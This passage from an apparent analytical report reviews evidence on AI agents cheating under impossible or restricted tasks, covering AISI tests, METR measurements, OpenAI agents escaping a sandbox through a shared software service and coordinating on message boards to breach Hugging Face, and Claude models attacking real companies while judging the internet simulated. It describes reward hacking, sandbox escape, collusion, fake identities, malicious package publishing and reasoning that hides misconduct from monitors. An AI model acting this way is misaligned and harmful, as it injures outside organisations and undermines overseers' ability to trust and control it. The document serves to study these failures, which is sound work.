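In *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, Ivanov (2025) tested agents with much clearer instructions. Each agent had to answer five multiple-choice questions about invented facts. The questions offered answers A to D, but the program accepted only F, so even a lucky guess would fail.

The agent worked in one folder on a computer, and software blocked access to the folder with the answers. The agent had instructions not to cheat, along with warnings that it was being monitored and would automatically fail if it left its folder.

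Ivanov gave seven models 25 runs each. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to cheat in 23 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of its runs and o3 in four. The other four tried at most once each, although one, DeepSeek-R1, often failed to use its tools properly. Most attempts failed, and o4-mini succeeded in only 3 of its 23. Some agents found the accepted answers but stopped, explaining that the quiz was impossible to solve.

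The folder was a small sandbox, and several models tried to reach things outside it. But the files outside existed only for the experiment, and the barriers were deliberately simple. The quiz shows that some models will break an explicit rule when they can't succeed otherwise. But it had no solvable version, and no version without the ban or the surveillance, so it can't show whether the impossible questions made models more likely to break the rule or whether the warnings made them less likely.

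### Changing only the time limit

*When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of making a task impossible. Agents had to write a program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. Python's built-in sorting function was fast enough for the two looser limits, but no Python program could meet the two tighter ones without cheating.

Each model had six runs at every time limit, one with each of the same six sets of instructions. Some sets threatened the agent with replacement or reduced autonomy if it failed, and half explicitly prohibited changes to the tests.

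| Model | Cheating when the task was possible | Cheating when it was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Overall, cheating rose from 0 of 48 runs to 34 of 48 (71%). A time limit is a limit on means, so here a restriction clearly made an optimiser more likely to use loopholes. The count covers every run, including those in which the cheating failed, so the rise doesn't just reflect a fall in honest successes.

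However, the loopholes were all inside the test environment. The experiment also compares a very easy task with an impossible one, so it provides little evidence about the more common case of a restriction that makes honest work somewhat harder. The prompts were meant to elicit cheating and encouraged agents to consider all possibilities. Their wording didn't change between time limits, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it may have made the difference larger.

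Explicit prohibitions reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no clear effect on the other two models. All four cheated at least once despite a prohibition.

### Cheating in AISI's security tests

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in tests that were mostly meant to be solvable. In these tests, an agent is supposed to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, but only within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside that scope or against explicit rules, taken to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. The definition includes failed attempts and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

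No prompt asked the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with at least one attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure is 67 of 475 runs, so chance could easily shift it by three percentage points either way. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. An automatic monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

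AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and suggests that training methods strongly affect how often models cheat. Ivanov also found no clear trend, but in *ImpossibleBench* more capable models generally cheated more. AISI tested five models from two companies, so its data can't fully separate the effects of capability from those of each company's training. The cheating rates also don't isolate the effect of the rules, because they don't come from the same tasks run under looser and tighter rules.

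One task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that restriction drives an optimiser out of its sandbox, because the permitted route was closed and the agent acted outside the test. But it is a single incident, and nobody can tell how much the misconfiguration contributed without repeated runs of the same task, correctly configured. The agent also needed an internet connection, so tighter restrictions would have blocked this route.

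### Unauthorised actions with internet access allowed

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a more serious case. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

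AISI had allowed the connection the agents used, so they didn't escape from a sealed environment. In the OpenAI security test that spread to Hugging Face the same month, agents had to find a way onto the internet. AISI's incident shows that agents can go beyond what their task permits even when they aren't confined.

In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the permitted scope, which may have contributed to its behavior. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards out-of-scope solutions. But agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection.

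Comparing the faulty prompts with the correct ones would come close to isolating the effect of a blocked route, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so its behaviour could raise the count in several runs.

AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were affecting real people, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. It responded by restricting internet access, which removes a means of cheating, and by checking that every task has a permitted solution, which removes a possible reason to cheat. It also added monitoring during tests.

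Internet access also leads to less dramatic cheating. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. In one setting, the models have open internet access and are told not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, which a fully isolated agent can't do. These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks.

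### A time horizon that depends on how cheating is counted

Frequent cheating makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

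| Treatment of attempted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The same runs can give different time horizons depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four attempts are left out. Its 50% time horizon is therefore below 20 hours, above 20 hours or exactly 20 hours, respectively.

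Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheated mainly when honest work was failing, as the sorting experiment and Gui's results suggest, it would have failed most of them. In the example, the right success rate would then be close to 30%. But if it cheated on tasks that it could have solved honestly, counting every such attempt as a failure would underestimate its ability.

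Leaving out the cheating also removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimate for long tasks considerably. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier received a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

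All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating, which can be difficult. Models in AISI's security tests didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its own.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warns that if later models misbehave much less often in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection.

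## The OpenAI security test that spread to Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. About 700 agents joined the attack, whereas in AISI's misconfigured test a single agent with an impossible task had acted outside its sandbox. Most of the tasks that the OpenAI agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any model.

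### The task and the score

The test was ExploitGym, which Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built from 898 real flaws in widely used software. An agent receives the software, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. As proof, it submits a *flag*, a secret string that the agent should be able to get only through a successful attack.

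A correct flag is an imperfect proxy for exploiting the intended flaw, because an agent can often reach the flag through an easier one. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120, so counting flags would have overstated its success by 75%. Their version of the test therefore has a second AI read the record of each attempt and reject any that took another route. One such judge agreed with human reviewers on all 58 attempts in a trial.

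OpenAI left out this second check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scoring program did not look at how an agent had obtained its flag. The true goal was to measure accurately how well a model can exploit a given flaw, and the proxy was a correct flag. But the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents had reason to expect a stricter proxy than the one OpenAI used.

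### The sandbox

Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous security work because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched it for them. Because the service could reach the internet, it was a possible way out of the sandbox. Many agents shared it, so one agent could also use it to leave a message for another.

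METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. A 28 July update to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) describes it as a prototype that was never meant for release and that the company has since deactivated.

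### From the first message to the public disclosure

OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this activity at about this time. |
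| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff on call advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes. Agents regain internet access and start new message boards. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
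| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the test, informs Hugging Face and announces its role. |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, but that the evaluation continued.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They copied passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of source code. They also used somebody's account at another online service and took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face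 counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the agents were looking for

METR concludes that most agents in the intrusion were more interested in finding out how the scoring worked than in stealing the test's answers, the motive given in early accounts. It had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The AI labeled the main motive as learning about the scorer for around 60% of them, and as finding solutions or records of other attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

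The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had a correct flag, worked out from public material about the test, and OpenAI's program would have accepted it. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the check on how an agent got its flag, and they told the others that a flag alone would not be enough. Agents often kept working on the intrusion days after finding the right flag. Some also tried to deceive or interfere with the scorer but found no general method that worked.

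Similarly, the delivery firm's optimiser, working without maps, went into the live database only after the firm had banned a shortcut that stayed inside the test. The agents' shortcut was to submit the flags they had worked out, but they believed a check ruled this out, though OpenAI had never installed one. If they had known the real scoring rule, they might have submitted their flags and stopped, and OpenAI would have had inflated scores instead of a break-in. But agents had reached the internet before they read about the check, so their belief in it can't explain why they first left the sandbox.

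### The 198 unsolved tasks

OpenAI's most striking evidence about the cause concerns the hardest tasks. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents discussed *D* tasks altogether, the share of unsolved tasks they discussed, divided by the share of solved ones, is:

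(0.93 × *D* / 198) ÷ (0.07 × *D* / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

If OpenAI counted each task once, the percentages also show that few solved tasks appeared on the board. Even if the agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, these would be 93% of about 213 tasks. That leaves at most about 15 solved tasks, or about 2% of all solved tasks.

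A ratio this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is consistent with agents looking for forbidden routes when the permitted one fails, but it doesn't prove this, because unsolved tasks differ from solved ones in other ways that could also lead agents to the board.

### Time, company and difficulty

An agent stops once it has solved its task and submitted the flag, so agents that can't solve their tasks run for longer. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, whatever its task. If agents with easy tasks stop after one hour and agents with unsolved tasks run for 48, then 1% of the first group and 38% of the second will find it, and the difference will be due only to how long they ran.

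The agents also influenced one another. The main board began with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Newcomers could read that tasks like theirs were impossible and that other agents were already cheating, so the 1,200 agents don't provide independent evidence of how agents respond to impossible tasks. One agent gave both reasons for continuing the attack: "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated because Hugging Face was not part of its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

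OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents are allowed to work together. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. An agent maximising only its own score would not do that, so the usual account of proxy maximisation doesn't fully describe this group.

It is also hard to separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a difficult one. When the agent started the main board, it had already decided that its task was impossible, but it had begun looking for a way to cheat about seven hours earlier. A task that only seemed very hard may have been enough to start the search.

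Finally, the 93% describes what agents talked about. Agents have more reason to ask for help with hard tasks than easy ones, and asking for help is a much smaller breach than attacking another company. OpenAI gives no corresponding percentage for the agents that joined the attack.

### Unsolved and unsolvable

An unsolved task is also not necessarily impossible. In the May 2026 paper, the agents that Wang and colleagues tested solved 239 tasks between them. By July, OpenAI's models had produced correct flags for 700. At least 461 of these were tasks that no agent in the paper had solved by the intended route, although OpenAI's looser scoring may account for some of them. Better models may solve some of the remaining 198 too.

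Conversely, some of the 700 solved tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs (about 270 to 360 tasks) can't be exploited through the specified flaw. If so, models found flags for at least 70 such tasks by routes that the instructions ruled out. The estimate is uncertain because the creators lack known solutions for some tasks, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only "a few" tasks that they suspected were impossible.

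Some agents given such a task do not look for a way out of the test. In the May tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that the flaw could not be exploited. Other agents reached the same conclusion and searched the target software for a different flaw, which broke the task's rules but stayed inside the test.

Even at OpenAI, most agents with unsolved tasks probably never joined the board. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had unsolved tasks. The board had 1,200 participants, so even if all of them had unsolved tasks, nearly three-quarters of the 4,400 would never have joined.

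### More reasoning, more participation

OpenAI let the agents use different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its public products allow. The more reasoning an agent used, the more likely it was to take part in the message board.

This evidence is somewhat better than the comparison of tasks, because OpenAI set the limits itself. If it gave each task to agents with a similar mix of limits, differences between tasks can't explain the result. The two remaining explanations are that more reasoning gives an agent more chances to come across the board, and that an agent turns to forbidden methods once it has run out of permitted ones.

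On either explanation, a lower cap on reasoning would probably have reduced participation, so limiting search in this way seems to help. But it would also have made the test less informative. In the May tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the usual two-hour limit, so a short test would have understated what it could do.

### Rewards for probing during training

The research model had learned to look for ways around obstacles before it took the test. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the shared software service and failed.

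Other attempts succeeded and earned a positive reward. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of parts of the computer it had no permission to change and altered the time.

OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Probing was particularly common when tools or internet access that the agent expected were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair exercises with these faults but says it can't ensure that every exercise has an intended solution at the scale of its training.

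A missing tool could make training reinforce tampering more strongly. Many training methods strengthen a behaviour in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 100 attempts at a working exercise include 60 honest successes and three by tampering, and each success earns 1 point. The average reward is 0.63, so each success exceeds it by 0.37. If the tool is missing, the honest successes disappear and the average drops to 0.03, so each success by tampering exceeds it by 0.97. Each act of tampering would then get 2.6 times as much reinforcement as before, and honest work would get none.

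Removing a tool can therefore have a lasting effect. In the earlier sorting experiment, an impossible time limit changed what agents did on that task. A model trained on many such tasks could also learn to tamper with later ones, including those it could do honestly.

OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour may have contributed to the incident. It hasn't reported training a similar model without the faulty exercises for comparison. Access to more tools doesn't always prevent the problem either. On 13 May, an agent with controlled internet access couldn't find a file it needed, and it tried to get the file with a Hugging Face user's login token that it had found exposed online.

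### The hundredfold drop

Preliminary experiments by OpenAI suggest that an impossible task is not enough on its own to cause a break-in. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. Replacing the light, generic instructions used for research models with the instructions and agent software of OpenAI's public products could reduce this tendency by more than 99%.

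The public instructions encourage a model to stay within its task, but the experiments also changed the agent software, so it's unclear which change mattered more. OpenAI also doesn't identify the model it tested. OpenAI had stopped running the main research model by 25 July, so the results may come from a less persistent model that follows such instructions more readily.

Still, the result agrees with the controlled tests of impossible coding tasks, where clearer instructions sometimes removed nearly all the cheating. Confusion about priorities explains less of what happened at OpenAI, because the instructions named the only flaw agents were permitted to exploit, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. A few refused to take part for that reason, but METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the others did.

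Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough when agents can share what they find. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 agents (5%) would compromise an outside system under the research set-up. After the drop, ten would still do so, and one of them could post a working method where thousands of others might see it. Keeping the agents apart would limit how far one agent's discovery could spread.

### The independent investigation

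Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour. In their account, impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved existing software, agents often searched the service that supplied software packages, where they found one another's messages. Many agents were running at once, some for several days, which made ambitious joint projects possible.

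The investigators had much better access than outsiders usually get, but it had limits that matter for the question of cause:

- OpenAI supplied the records, and found nearly all of them by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators could read why those agents joined but couldn't compare them with similar agents that didn't.
- They couldn't run the main research model, so they had no way to give it solvable and impossible tasks and watch what it did.
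- The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.
- They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the two models involved. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

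In July, before the detailed August reports appeared, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) compared OpenAI's first disclosure with Anthropic's account of Claude models that had live internet access although their instructions described an offline simulation. Siddik argues that the two accounts cannot establish a common mechanism, how often such incidents happen, or which choices of goal, model or tools make them likely. Those later reports give far more detail about what OpenAI's agents did and thought, but they describe one incident, in which the agents' tasks, running times and contact with one another all varied together.

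A more direct test would give the same model matched pairs of tasks, one with an exploitable flaw and one with a flaw that can't be exploited. Each agent would have the same amount of time and work in a fully sealed copy of the original set-up, with no contact with the others. Researchers would count all attempts to leave the sandbox, including failed ones.

OpenAI is already tightening the isolation of its sandboxes, and it now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. It says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so that an agent given an impossible task could earn credit without cheating. A similar option sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models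 in *ImpossibleBench*, but those agents worked alone on much smaller tasks.

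## Claude models that were told the internet was simulated

OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their sandbox. In tests that Anthropic disclosed the same month, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but their connection was open, so they didn't have to escape a sandbox to reach the internet.

### Four incidents in seven runs

The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, misunderstood each other about internet access, and the connection stayed open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* now includes a correction that the models did not "escape".

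As in OpenAI's test, the proxy was a correct flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts put no limits on where a model could look for the flag. They therefore did not rule out attacking a real company, and the false statement about the internet implied that the models could not reach one.

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth from January 2026, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

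| Model | Problem with the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
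| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed a way to get code onto its target | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software library, and used a security firm's leaked credentials | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the incidents, the model went outside the exercise after the intended route had failed. The version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from doing so. These cases fit the claim that blocking honest work can lead an optimiser to act outside its sandbox. The Mythos 5 incident is less clear, because a document in the exercise mentioned a package that employees would install but that didn't yet exist in PyPI, and Anthropic is unsure whether exploiting this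 was the intended solution.

The six runs in the first review amount to about one in 23,500 runs reviewed. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model attacks outsiders when its task is blocked, because the review also covered runs in which nothing went wrong with the exercise. In AISI's security test, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

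### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The models had false information about their surroundings, and security exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped by itself.

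By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (pursuing a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that its main evidence was what they had written.

The two explanations are compatible. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed how the models reasoned about the evidence they had.

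Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a different document and is based on that document alone.

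### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the (genuine) security certificates and the computers showed the year as 2026.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have told that the internet was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The copies were asked the question directly, which explains some of the gap, but not the many cases where Mythos 5 did address the question and gave the opposite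 answer.

A model could honestly start by strongly presuming that it is in a simulation, since many of its training exercises are simulations. Suppose it considers a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of reality is five times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, it should still be 95% sure that it is in a simulation. After three, the real internet is slightly more likely, and after six, the real internet is over 99% likely.

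That calculation assumes the signs are independent. If the model instead assumes that somebody has built a perfect copy of the internet, it would expect to see every sign of reality in the copy too, so no amount of evidence can count against that assumption. The internal research model reached a similar conclusion after long deliberation and several tests. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

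Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, at around action 70 of 1,881, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the people running the test wouldn't see its answer (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

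This order of events suggests that the plan influenced the belief at least as much as the reverse. Anthropic looked for further evidence by translating the model's activations into text. For 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translated text contained signs that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because such translations can be false.

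### Replaying the runs with different evidence

To test what drove the models' actions, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from chosen points. The table shows the share of replays in which a model kept acting outside the exercise. The rates for unedited transcripts differ because the replays started at different points.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Without change | With change |
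|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were in scope | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

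With the hints, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on as often as before. A blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because its website was reachable and had the right name. Further proof that the company existed therefore made no difference, while signs that the model lacked permission contradicted that assumption. With the notice in place, it did almost nothing beyond reading pages and data.

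Opus 4.7 therefore responded more readily than Mythos 5 to evidence in its surroundings, but only to evidence about permission. Explicit limits worked on both models, but their effect on Mythos 5 weakened after a few turns of its own activity, which is a problem for tests that run for thousands of turns.

The replays also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When replayed from the same point in the transcript, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions 68% of the time. But if it tended to repeat the same decision, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

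In one change, Anthropic lifted a restriction by telling the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that began when its target went down, the model always ended the exercise within four turns. In replays that began after it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. As in *ImpossibleBench*, giving the model an honest way to finish made a large difference, and here it worked best when the model had that option early.

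### Repeating the situation in simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one version, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outside system. In another version, agents had ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

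| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5. But in the capture-the-flag exercise, they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady improvement. The coding tasks show a clearer improvement over time. A model's behaviour in one exercise is also a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other, since Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of its capture-the-flag runs but never tried to escape in the coding tasks.

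Anthropic advises caution about all these rates because an automated auditor built each situation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use. A language model also wrote the messages that supposedly came from people, which may have made them recognizable as fake.

In every harmful capture-the-flag run, the model believed that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 seemed to treat everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

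Anthropic also simulated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, using a task that no model could complete honestly. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on exercises that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs. An impossible task was not enough to cause this attack. The difference between the two versions of Opus 4.8 is evidence that training with loopholes can make a model more likely to leave its sandbox.

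### What a simulated test measures

Unlike Ofria's digital organisms, a language model can behave differently because it concludes that it is in a test. If *s* is the share of situations that a model treats as simulated, then:

harm rate = *s* × (harm rate when it thinks "simulated") + (1 − *s*) × (harm rate when it thinks "real")

A test can have a very different *s* from ordinary use. The table gives three invented models.

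| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate when it thinks "simulated" | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Harm rate when it thinks "real" | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Share of tests it treats as simulated | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of real situations it treats as simulated | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| **Harm rate in tests** | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| **Harm rate in real situations** | 1% | 20% | 19% |

Models A and B get the same test result, although B is 20 times as dangerous in reality. B resembles a model whose biased reasoning leads it to believe, when its task is blocked, that it is in a simulation. Model C looks safest in tests because it behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, but in reality it is almost as dangerous as B. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

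Improvements in newer models' behavior are hard to interpret because they could come from better training or from awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in work on the AISI incident.
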